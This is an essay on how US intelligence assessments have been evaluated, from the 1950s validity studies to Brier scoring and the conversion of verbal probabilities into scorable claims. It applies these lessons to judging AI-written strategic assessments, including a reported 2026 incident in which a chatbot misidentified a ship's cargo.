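# What the evaluation of intelligence analysis teaches about judging AI strategic assessments

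## Strategic assessments and the ways to judge them

A strategic assessment is a judgment, written to inform a decision, about what foreign states or other actors are doing, intend to do or will do. Intelligence agencies produce these assessments for presidents, diplomats and military commanders, who usually have to act before the facts are known. Since the 1950s, the agencies and the scholars who study them have tried to find out how good the assessments are by reviewing old estimates, scoring forecasts, running prediction markets and tournaments, and grading analysts' methods. AI systems now write assessments of the same kind, which raises the question of how far officials should rely on them.

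Intelligence assessments are hard to judge, first of all because the people who need them cannot check them first-hand. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegated work. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot walk up to an enemy's missile site, so both have an intelligence service observe and interpret for them.

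In the United States, the most formal paper of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), an assessment of a strategic question whose text the intelligence agencies agree on together. Its main conclusions, called key judgments, come first, and a busy reader may read nothing else. The agencies also produce shorter, faster papers every day, including the President's Daily Brief. None of these papers is an instruction to policymakers. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former reviewer of the Daily Brief stresses that policymakers are free to dismiss an analytic judgment and often do.

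### What an assessment contains

Here is a very short one, about two invented countries:

> Northland has moved two armoured brigades to its border with Eastmark since May. It will very likely hold a large exercise there before 1 October. If Eastmark signs the basing agreement with its ally, Northland will probably close the strait to Eastmark's shipping within a month. Northland's president wants to frighten Eastmark's voters before their election and is not preparing an invasion.

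The opening sentence is a claim about the present, so it is already true or false when the analyst writes it. To check it, an evaluator needs better evidence but does not have to wait for later events.

The sentence about the exercise is a forecast. By October we will know, at least mostly, whether it was right. Some doubt may remain because "large" could mean five thousand troops or fifty thousand. If the analyst had written "more than 10,000 troops", the sentence would be a resolvable judgment, meaning a claim that later evidence will show to be true or false under a rule fixed in advance.

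The sentence about the strait is a conditional claim, so if Eastmark never signs the agreement, later events won't show whether the analyst was right. Yet it may be the sentence the reader most needs, because Eastmark's ally has to decide whether to offer the agreement. If the ally withdraws the offer because of the assessment, the event that would have tested the claim won't happen. Policy feedback is the effect that an assessment has on the event it describes through the actions people take in response.

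The last sentence interprets the president's motive. A quiet border next spring would not settle whether that interpretation is right, since he may have planned an invasion and then backed out. The evidence that would settle it is in Northland's archives, if anyone wrote it down.

### Words for chances

Verbal probabilities are words that state a chance, such as "very likely" and "probably". Analysts have long argued over whether to use numbers instead, and in January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines. Pressure to standardise the language grew after the flawed October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, in which the agencies stated levels of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required regular evaluation of intelligence products, including whether they express uncertainty properly.

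The rule now in force is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015); ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. Later amendments to the directive concern training and the official who hears analysts' complaints. An analyst who wants to express likelihood must choose from one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same seven ranges:

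| Range | Terms | Alternative terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

So the chance that Northland holds its exercise is between 80 and 95 per cent, and the chance that the strait is closed if Eastmark signs is between 55 and 80 per cent. Neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so a chance of exactly 20 per cent fits two of them, and there is no term for zero or certainty.

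Likelihood differs from confidence. In the directive, confidence means how far the analyst trusts the basis of a judgment, given the amount and quality of the source material and how well the analyst knows the subject. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Because readers confuse the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

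*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief article by a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments, reports that only a tiny percentage of them used the ICD 203 framework. It says analysts use "likely" and "unlikely" because the words work, without thinking about ranges. It also complains that the scale demands precision to within five points, but that is true only at the extremes, since "likely" spans twenty-five. The claim about how rarely analysts use the framework is one person's recollection, but if it is anywhere near right, an evaluator who finds "likely" in an old paper cannot safely assume that the writer meant 55 to 80 per cent.

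### Four things to measure

A year after the Northland paper was written, an evaluator could judge it by four tests. The first is accuracy, or whether its claims turned out to be true. The second is method, or whether the analyst reached those claims properly from the evidence at hand. US agencies grade the method of their own work against the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203. These require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, keep evidence apart from assumption, and consider other explanations. Some analysts also use a structured analytic technique, a written step-by-step procedure meant to make their reasoning explicit and less biased. The third test is whether the paper prevented surprise, so that nothing important caught the reader unprepared. The fourth is whether it was useful to the person who had to decide.

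An assessment can be accurate, well reasoned or useful without being all three. A careful analyst can be wrong about a question that a careless one guesses correctly. A true and well-argued paper can't inform a decision if it arrives the day after the decision is made.

The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin finds fault with every criterion commonly used to judge analysis. Accuracy as an absolute standard demands perfection, which no analyst can achieve. Scholars therefore turned to a relative standard, the ratio of successes to failures, and often compare it to a baseball player's batting average. Marrin objects that nobody can determine what the average is or ought to be. The political scientist Robert Jervis once suggested that being right about one time in three would be doing quite well. Woodrow Kuhns asked how bad the record was and answered that no one knows. The average also depends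 on who picks the questions, since an analyst can be right every week by predicting that Switzerland will have no coup. The directive addresses this temptation with a rule that analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to lower the risk of being wrong.

Marrin considers the prevention of surprise no better as a standard, because it assumes omniscience. It also lets analysts escape blame for surprise by warning of everything, and after a while readers stop listening. When a reader acts on a warning and heads off the danger, this policy feedback makes the warning look like a false alarm in the record.

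Sherman Kent, one of the Cold War founders of American analytic method, considered analysis useless if it was inaccurate, incomplete, late or unconnected to any decision, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*. Customer satisfaction can be a poor measure of usefulness, however. In 1953, Roger Hilsman described a practice he called backstopping, in which analysts search mechanically for facts that support a decision already taken. He noticed that decision-makers seemed most pleased with it. An evaluator who relied on reader satisfaction would have rated those analysts highly.

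Evaluators can grade an assessment's method without knowing how events turned out, but grading method has its own problems. The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft can become a performance for the bureaucracy. Competent people also disagree about what good method looks like in a given paper. The CIA's director ordered the agency to retract or revise 19 reports to remove bias, on the advice of an outside board that had reviewed hundreds of products. Several former officials read the three reports that the agency published in redacted form and found no fundamental flaw in their tradecraft, and the former reviewer in The Contrarian agrees.

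Marrin concludes that the field has no agreed best criterion for judging intelligence analysis because it has no agreed view of what the analysis is for. That seems right about the profession as a whole. But an official deciding whether to rely on one source, human or machine, for one kind of work can settle the purpose first and then choose a measure that suits it.

### Scoring a forecast

Part of Marrin's complaint about the batting average also has an arithmetical answer. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

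BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so a confident mistake raises the score sharply. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

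That 0.25 is a poor benchmark. Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions about possible coups, invasions and treaty withdrawals, and 20 of the events happen. The base rate, how often events of the given kind happen, is 20 per cent. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and answers 20 per cent to every question scores 0.16. This is the simplest forecast to beat, and comparing other scores with it gives evaluators some basis for calling them good or bad, which Marrin could not find in the batting average. The comparison holds only for the same set of questions. A score of 0.16 would be very poor on questions about coups in Switzerland, where the base rate is close to zero.

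The forecaster who always says 20 per cent is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But this forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Another analyst might say 80 per cent for 20 of the questions, where 16 of the events happen, and 5 per cent for the other 80, where 4 happen. That analyst is equally well calibrated, can also tell the dangerous cases from the safe ones, and scores 0.07.

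Suppose a timid colleague sorts the questions into the same two piles but says 55 per cent for the dangerous pile and 45 per cent for the safe one. The colleague scores about 0.21, worse than the forecaster who knew only the base rate. A decision-maker might still prefer the colleague, because a little arithmetic can correct bad calibration afterwards, but nobody can tell from a flat 20 per cent which country to worry about. An evaluator should therefore look at calibration and discrimination separately as well as at the combined score.

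Published Brier scores use two scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, "yes" and "no" alike, so scores run from 0 to 2 and a constant forecast of 50 per cent earns 0.5. Some papers on forecasting tournaments follow it. For yes-or-no questions, halving their scores converts them to the 0 to 1 scale used here. A reader who misses the difference could think one team of forecasters is twice as bad as another when the two are equally accurate.

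### AI as the author

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he dated this to the previous year, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no human was involved. Neither outlet gives the report's subject or describes how anyone checked it, so the announcement is evidence of the agency's intent more than of the report's quality.

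Ellis wants AI "coworkers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They will draft key judgments, edit, and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents and the agency to treat the tools as an "autonomous mission partner". He also said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but it is hard to see how a system could draft key judgments without doing some of the thinking, since they are the part the reader acts on.

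An evaluator might begin with the system's forecasts. The quick way is a backtest, in which a model forecasts events that happened after its training cutoff, the date when its training data is supposed to end, so it should not know the outcomes. If information about an outcome reaches the model anyway, which is called leakage, the score means little. A live test prevents leakage because the evaluator records the forecast before the event happens, but the evaluator then has to wait for the outcome.

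But an assessment contains more than forecasts. In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed that the report was false.

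Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding in the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026), they went back to the original data and found that it did not support the identification.

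The story rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source said the report "almost started a war", but Perfil cautions that there is too little public evidence to show whether a boarding would have led to a clash.

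If the account is right, the error concerned a present fact, whether the ship had the components on board, rather than a future event. An evaluator could have tested the same chatbot on hundreds of questions about future coups and elections and found an excellent Brier score without learning whether it could read a cargo manifest. Grading the finished report might not have helped much either, because the second use of AI had put a false finding in the format that commanders are used to trusting. A person caught the error by comparing the claim with its source. According to Ynetnews, officials told CNN that there was not yet a single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation, and one source said that the ship was not an isolated case.

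Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, also raised public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data for a strike in Minab, Iran. The senators released no independent evidence for either failure. They want tradecraft standards strong enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Marrin thought it unreasonable to demand such perfection from human analysts. No inspector general appears to have published findings by early October 2026.

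## Checking old estimates against events

Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship by comparing one claim with its source. An agency that wants to know how good its assessments usually are has to check hundreds of claims, many of them about the future, and wait for events to settle them. American intelligence first tried this in the 1950s.

### The validity studies

The outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 looked like an intelligence failure, and from 1952 the agencies wrote "postmortems" on selected National Intelligence Estimates. These listed gaps in collection and research but did not assess whether the estimates had been right. In April 1955 the heads of the agencies, meeting as the Intelligence Advisory Committee, approved a second kind of review, called a validity study. Analysts would compare an estimate's judgments with what had happened in the roughly six months to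 a year since it came out.

Whenever the agencies revised an estimate, each contributor sent in a critique of the old version. The Board of National Estimates, the senior panel under Sherman Kent that oversaw drafting, combined the critiques into a study and cleared it with the agencies, so the people who had written the estimates also evaluated them. Between 1955 and 1962 they completed about 150 of these studies, covering more than 200 estimates.

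A typical study had a page or two of findings and concluded that the judgments were valid, that they were wrong, or that it was too early to tell. Most were found valid. The studies included no counts or percentages, and no written rule for reaching a verdict has turned up in the declassified files. Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, recalled in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that he once thought he could count the right and wrong judgments in the papers and work out a batting average. He tried, and "it proved to be impossible".

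Without a rule for scoring estimates, the reviewers could be harsh or lenient. In 1956 the agencies gave a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement in Algeria within twelve months. No settlement came, and the reviewers called the estimate incorrect. But "somewhat better than even" also implies a nearly even chance of no settlement. If the analysts meant 55 per cent, their Brier score on the question was 0.30, not much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving even odds. The reviewers were more lenient with a 1956 estimate on Soviet science that had missed some specific developments. They ruled that this "in no way affected the validity of the main estimates", because intelligence does not expect to predict such things. Both rulings may have been sensible, but nobody can tell now because nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as a miss.

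A verdict on an old estimate could also become outdated. In July 1959 reviewers decided that a 1958 estimate had been too cautious about Chinese economic growth. By 1963 contributors to the CIA's journal were arguing over why Western estimates of China's economy had been so wrong.

The programme faded out, probably in late 1962. Kent wrote that his office was dismayed that it had failed to do the studies more convincingly, and "much relieved" when the committee let them lapse. Marchio recounts in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) that the agencies turned in the 1970s to grading the quality of their papers, an effort that lasted only 20 months.

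### Eighty estimates on the Soviet Union

In the most useful of the studies, from 1958, Smith reviewed more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union that the agencies had produced between 1950 and 1957. He thought the great majority of the hundreds of judgments they contained were sound, though he could be certain of this in comparatively few cases. He also found three errors that he called "truly serious". The analysts did not foresee how Soviet policy, especially foreign policy, would change after Stalin's death, and they took a long time to recognise the change. They gave no hint that the Soviet satellites in Eastern Europe might rise up, as they did in late 1956. They also did not expect the Soviet Union to intervene in the Middle East in 1955.

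Smith noticed that the most important wrong estimates were all political and came from "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur in the Soviet Bloc". He did not go as far as calling this a persistent tendency that the agencies could correct through training, but he thought they had to deal with it. The other validity studies partly support him, because in many of the judgments that reviewers marked wrong, analysts had underrated nationalism or popular unrest.

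An overall accuracy rate would have hidden this pattern, because an analyst who always predicts no change scores well until a major change occurs. Smith found it by comparing the errors side by side. His evidence is statistically weak, since he chose the three errors himself and with hindsight. But it gave the agencies something to work on, which they would not have had if he had only told them that most of their judgments were sound.

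### Smith's objections and a reply

By 1969 Smith had given up on scoring the estimates. He argued that a complete statistical audit was impossible, and that it would not be a fair way to judge them even if someone managed it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) answered his objections and those of later sceptics in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

Smith's first point was the amount of work. The agencies had issued 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950, and scoring them all would mean reading at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people, each checking one judgment a day, could keep ahead of new ones. That is true only if all four work every day of the year. Smith's figure comes to about 1,300 judgments a year, and four people working 250 days each would check 1,000. Six people would check 1,500, which is enough to keep ahead.

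He also doubted that the score would mean anything. Even if 95 per cent of the judgments turned out right, he thought, most had been too easy to be proud of, and the average would mean about as much as a major-league team's average against a scrub team. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that nobody should compare raw scores on easy and hard questions. They suggest comparing analysts who work on similar issues, and perhaps having independent raters judge in advance how predictable each question is.

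This deals with easy questions but helps less with one of Smith's own examples. An analyst in 1958 might have remarked in passing that he expected no change in relations between Moscow and Beijing. Hardly anyone would have questioned the remark then, but after the two countries fell out it would have ranked among the worst errors on record. A rater in 1958 would probably have marked that question as easy too.

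The wording of estimates was also a problem. If the agencies wrote that something would "probably" happen, meaning a chance of about 60 per cent, and it did not, Smith could not decide whether they had been wrong, 60 per cent wrong or unlucky. Nobody can decide that for a single judgment, but an evaluator can collect every judgment worded "probably" and count how many came true. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this does not require analysts to give numbers. An evaluator who wants a Brier score can give each word the midpoint of its range, so analysts need not change how they write. Other sceptics object that averages are meaningless because every intelligence question is unique. The reply is that uniqueness is the reason to test judgment, since if the same question kept coming up, the agency could look up how often the answer had been yes and would not need the analyst.

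Smith's hardest case was the estimate of 19 September 1962 on Cuba. The analysts discussed at some length whether the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles on the island. They never wrote that it probably would not, but readers came away with that impression, and in October the Americans found the missiles. Smith imagined a better version, in which the analysts called the deployment unlikely but advised the government to prepare for it, and he supposed that it would still have counted as wrong. Brier scoring is a little less harsh than he feared. A forecast of 20 per cent would have scored 0.64 and a forecast of 5 per cent 0.90, and either would be one entry among hundreds. But the score does not count the advice to prepare, which was the most useful part of Smith's version.

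The two sides disagree less than they seem to about judgments that nobody can check. Smith mentions estimates that some foreign leader is in serious trouble, after which nothing much happens, and the many sentences beginning with "if" whose condition is never met. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that nobody will ever verify some claims, such as those about a leader's state of mind. They would score the rest, just as hospitals record survival rates although they cannot measure every aspect of a patient's care. They recommend adding dates to vague claims, so that an analyst who expects Bashar al-Assad to fall writes "by 31 December 2015" instead of "soon". They do not discuss conditional judgments.

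Scoring old estimates against events is feasible, and a Canadian audit did it for two-thirds of the forecasts it collected. But Smith argued that a paper could be basically correct even if many of its statements were wrong, or basically wrong even if many were accurate, and that point still holds.

### The 1967 estimates and the box score

In 1972 Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, asked for a review of the most important estimates of 1967, reasoning that five years was long enough for the results to show. The reviewers, who may have included Smith, again gave no overall figure. They found that broad judgments about future capabilities and courses of action had generally held up well, as had judgments about specific capabilities that already existed in 1967. Predictions of specific future capabilities and force levels were "a more chancy business", sometimes accurate and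 sometimes far off.

They explained that specific new data seldom upset the broad judgments because those judgments rested on many considerations. That should worry an evaluator a little, because a judgment that no particular fact can upset is also hard to prove wrong, and it may have lasted five years for that reason.

Later in the 1970s the agencies kept a running score of their political estimates for one year. Half of the events never reached a clear outcome. In many of the remaining cases the event happened "but not quite in the way described", or it had been almost certain to happen anyway. A 1980 report on the estimates described the scoring effort as futile.

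The same report mentions an earlier study that found the general political estimates up to the 1960s were 75 to 80 per cent right. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, said in 2016 that the agency's figures looked like baseball fielding percentages, which for professionals are usually well above 95 per cent. Both figures are far above Jervis's one in three. Nobody can compare these figures without the lists of judgments and the rules for marking them, and the higher ones may only reflect easier questions.

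### How far ahead analysts could see

The reviewers of the 1967 estimates also found that analysts did better when they looked two or three years ahead than when they looked three to ten. Smith had noticed much the same. He thought projecting the number of Soviet weapons was the most precarious exercise of all, especially past two or three years. He was more confident about when new weapons would appear. In August 1969 Senator Thomas Dodd attacked the agencies for failing to foresee Soviet weapons, and Smith answered with a record of forecasts and arrivals. It included these:

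| Soviet development | Estimate issued | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bombers | 1950 | in service in 1953 | in service in 1954 |
| Test of a thermonuclear device | March 1953 | possible by mid-1955 | August 1953 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | October 1954 | ready for series production about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | operational in 1960 |
| Earth satellite | December 1955 | possible by 1958 | October 1957 |
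| Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system | 1959 | first operational capability possible in 1963–1966 | Moscow system began operating in 1968 |

Smith concluded that for fifteen or twenty years no important new Soviet weapon had appeared without advance notice in an estimate, and that wrong dates were usually too early. These five rows do not quite support his claim about dates. The bombers and the ABM system arrived later than forecast, but the thermonuclear test came nearly two years sooner, and the ICBM arrived at the earliest date the analysts had thought possible. Most of the forecasts also gave a date by which the Soviet Union could do something, which is weaker than saying it would. Smith also picked the examples himself to win an argument. Even so, the analysts were within about three years on weapons that arrived up to nine years after the forecast, which seems respectable.

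Analysts did much worse at predicting how many weapons the Soviet Union would build. In April 1989 the CIA reviewed its projections of Soviet intercontinental forces, and Garthoff reprints the review in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In the early 1960s, analysts took seriously Khrushchev's boast that his factories would turn out ICBMs like sausages, and they expected far too many. They cut their projections when overhead photographs showed very few, and the estimates of the mid-1960s then failed to anticipate a massive Soviet build-up. Through the 1970s the projections were accurate. The reviewers gave much of the credit to the SALT arms-control talks, because from 1971 analysts could use a ceiling on missile launchers and bombers to judge roughly what number to expect. The projections may have improved more because of the treaty than because analysts became more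 skilled.

Smith had denied that the agencies fell for Khrushchev's bluff. He blamed the overestimate mainly on American missile experts, who had misjudged how many ICBMs the Soviet Union could produce. He and the 1989 reviewers agree that the projections were much too high but disagree about why. An analyst trying to avoid the same mistake would need to know which explanation is right. A chapter in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* adds that the estimators rarely allowed for Soviet programmes that reacted to American ones.

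Garthoff also reprints a 1976 evaluation of the estimates of 1966 to 1975. It found that analysts were good at identifying new weapons once testing had begun, but much worse at judging how many the Soviet Union meant to deploy. They expected too few ICBMs and too many ABMs. For the most recent years the evaluators saw no problems with the estimates of force levels, partly because of SALT and partly because in 1970 the agencies had replaced a single range from low to high with several projections, each based on different assumptions. The new format made the analysts' task easier, but it makes an evaluator's harder, because one of several projections will often be close to the truth. For the same reason, an AI system that writes four scenarios without probabilities should get no credit when one of them comes true.

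Few old long-range forecasts can be scored properly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that many are too imprecise, and that by the due date nobody may be reliably measuring what was forecast. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores answers to questions that Tetlock wrote for that purpose. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and others how likely particular countries were to test a nuclear weapon and declare it within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to particular borders. The team scored the last answers in 2022. They had chosen subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well.

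| Subject | Events within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Score for always giving the overall base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 of 42 questions | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 9 of 40 questions | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The scores are averages over the three horizons. The nuclear specialists did clearly better than everyone else. The border specialists did no better than the others, although both groups beat the base rate. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of that growth is arithmetic, because more of the events have happened by year 25. A forecaster who knows only the base rate therefore also scores worse by then, at about 0.17 on the border questions.

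The study had only 13 participants in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. They gave quick guesses in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. The five nuclear "events" came from just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which appeared in both rounds. The specialists' lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the answers as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. They write that, given these shortcomings, they were surprised to find anything worth publishing.

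Still, the result fits the Cold War record fairly well. A nuclear programme takes years and needs reactors, engineers and money, which specialists can track. Border changes can depend on a war or a political collapse that nobody has planned yet. An evaluator should therefore score each subject and each time horizon separately, because a single average would mix questions experts can answer with ones they can't.

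### What to copy when the author is an AI system

Smith's count of 25,000 judgments included every subordinate clause. Evaluators of an AI system can start with the key judgments and log each one on the day the system delivers the paper. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose the same for human analysts, with a date stamp that prompts someone to record the outcome when it is due.

Smith's three serious errors were largely things the analysts had failed to say, and the log won't show what a system left out. The evaluator also needs someone else's list of the events that most surprised policymakers during the year, to check whether the system had assigned even a small probability to any of them.

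Before the outcome is known, the evaluator has to write down for each key judgment what would count as true, by what date and on whose evidence, and what to do if the event happens "not quite in the way described". Someone outside the team that built or runs the system should then give the verdict, which the Board of National Estimates never arranged for its own work. "Cannot tell" should remain a possible verdict, but the evaluator has to report how often it comes up. If half the judgments never resolve, as in the 1970s box score, a good score covers only the other half.

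Somebody then has to read the misses together, as Smith did, and note the direction of each error. The system may have predicted too little change or too much, for example, or underrated popular unrest. The direction may matter more for a machine than for a person. Different analysts make somewhat different mistakes, but an agency that gives every analyst the same model could have the same bias in all its papers.

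Long-range judgments are the hardest to check. Reviewers in 1972 could look back five years because the same offices, and some of the same people, were still writing estimates. An agency will probably have replaced today's AI system long before its ten-year forecasts can be checked. Until then, the evaluator can score the system's forecasts for the next year or two, and should warn readers that nobody has tested its ten-year forecasts.

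## Turning a written assessment into claims that can be scored

To score a written assessment, an evaluator has to find its judgments and turn them into a list of claims, each with a deadline, a rule for deciding whether it came true, and a probability. Analysts often put two judgments in one sentence and use a word such as "likely" instead of a number. Small choices in this process can change the final score a good deal, so the evaluator should write each one down.

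### Splitting and sorting

The evaluator splits the text until each line holds one claim that could be true or false by itself. The paper about Northland and Eastmark has four sentences but five claims, because its last sentence covers both what the president wants and what he is not preparing. The evaluator then sorts the claims into facts, forecasts, conditionals and interpretations:

| Claim | Kind | Rule for deciding it | Wording of the chance |
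|---|---|---|---|
| Northland has moved two armoured brigades to the border since May | fact | satellite images from before the paper's date | none |
| Northland will hold a large exercise there before 1 October | forecast | two major news agencies report more than 10,000 troops | "very likely" |
| If Eastmark signs the agreement, Northland will close the strait to its shipping within a month | conditional | Northland turns back Eastmark's ships for seven days; void if Eastmark does not sign | "probably" |
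| The president wants to frighten Eastmark's voters | interpretation | none | none |
| The president is not preparing an invasion | interpretation | none | none |

The evaluator can give a Brier score only to the forecast and, if Eastmark signs, the conditional. The evaluator can check the fact against its sources immediately, as officials did with the Chinese ship, but should report that result separately. Otherwise, a paper padded with easily confirmed facts would appear to forecast well. Whoever grades the method should assess the interpretations.

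Sorting claims is harder than the table suggests. For *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues extracted claims from 14 published documents, including the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. The estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq, and the researchers recorded this as a forecast that Turkey would eliminate it by July 2009. Three readers put the chance of this implied by the estimate at 70, 30 and 50 per cent, and the two people who checked the outcome also disagreed. The original sentence was about Turkey's intentions, so it should have been classed as an interpretation.

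A coder can also miss a forecast the analyst only implied. Many readers would take "not preparing an invasion" to mean that no invasion is coming, much as readers of the 1962 Cuba estimate concluded there would be no missiles. The evaluator can add "Northland will not invade before the election" to the list, marked as the evaluator's own wording, and score it separately.

### Deadlines and rules

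Each forecast needs a deadline, and the choice of preposition can change the period it covers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes instructions for a model that writes questions from news articles. The instructions distinguish "by June", which covers the whole period from now until June, from "in June", which covers only that month.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, turned claims from 41 US intelligence reports into questions with deadlines and rules for judging the outcome. They illustrate this with an invented passage in which analysts expect the danger of large-scale fighting inside Country X to grow over the coming year, and think it possible that Group 1 will challenge a militia belonging to Group 2. The resulting question asks whether there will be a lethal confrontation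 between the two groups before 1 January 2014. A confrontation counts as lethal if at least 100 people die within a week and a major news source confirms the deaths, and the deadline is midnight at the end of 31 December 2013. Government reviewers who took no part in the forecasting checked the questions and edited the definitions.

For 28 of their 99 questions, the researchers kept the reports' vague language, as in "Will elements of Group 1 seek to confront Group 2's militia?" Officials judged the outcomes at their own discretion and were able to decide all 28.

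Both kinds of question have a drawback. The analysts in the invented passage never mentioned 100 deaths. If the fighting had killed 90 people, their report would have been scored as wrong on the precise question, although most readers would say the analysts had warned them. The vague question is closer to what the report said, but an official has to judge the answer. The author is the best person to set the threshold, at the time of writing.

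### Numbers from a fixed scale

The simplest way to turn words into numbers is a fixed conversion scale, which works well if the writers used the same scale. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts from a division of Canadian strategic analysts who had done so. Barnes directed the division and had given the analysts a set list of terms, each matched to a number on a nine-point scale: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. "Very unlikely" meant 10 per cent and "almost certain" meant 90. As Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options, the division recorded the numbers but left them out of the reports it sent to readers. The numbers served to remind analysts what the terms were supposed to mean, and later made scoring possible.

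An evaluator of American intelligence papers can replace each probability term with the midpoint of its ICD 203 range, so "very likely" becomes 87.5 per cent and "probable" becomes 67.5 per cent. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) defends this choice. If the true figure for "very likely" is equally likely to lie anywhere between 80 and 95 per cent, its expected value is the midpoint.

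The choice of scale affects the score. "Almost certain" means 90 per cent on the Canadian scale and 97 per cent at the midpoint of the American range. If the event does not happen, the analyst scores 0.81 on the Canadian scale and 0.94 on the American one. The evaluator therefore has to use the scale the author had in mind, if there was one.

A scale also gives no probability for words it does not include. About 16 per cent of the forecasts in the Canadian reports used words such as "could" or "might", which the coders judged too imprecise to convert into probabilities.

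### Numbers from readers

Lehner's team, most of whom worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government, devised a method for scoring texts written without a standard probability scale. The researchers extract every unconditional forecast, in wording close to the original, and leave out conditional ones. Several readers then study the whole document and estimate the probability it implies for each event, setting aside their own opinions. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor these estimates, research whether each event happened and choose from five answers that run from true to false, with "I don't know" in the middle. The readers' estimates are averaged and scored like any other numerical forecast.

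One claim in the Iraq estimate was that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010), a paper on an early stage of the project, reports that five readers took this to mean a probability of 80, 85, 75, 85 and 70 per cent. The average, 79, seems a fair reading of the sentence. If the answers had been scattered from 10 to 90, the researchers would have taken that as evidence that the sentence was largely meaningless.

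The outcome was harder to establish. One expert ruled that outside actors had been a major driver, and the other could not answer. The researchers accepted one expert's verdict if no other expert contradicted it, so the estimate received a large penalty based on one person's view of what "major driver" meant.

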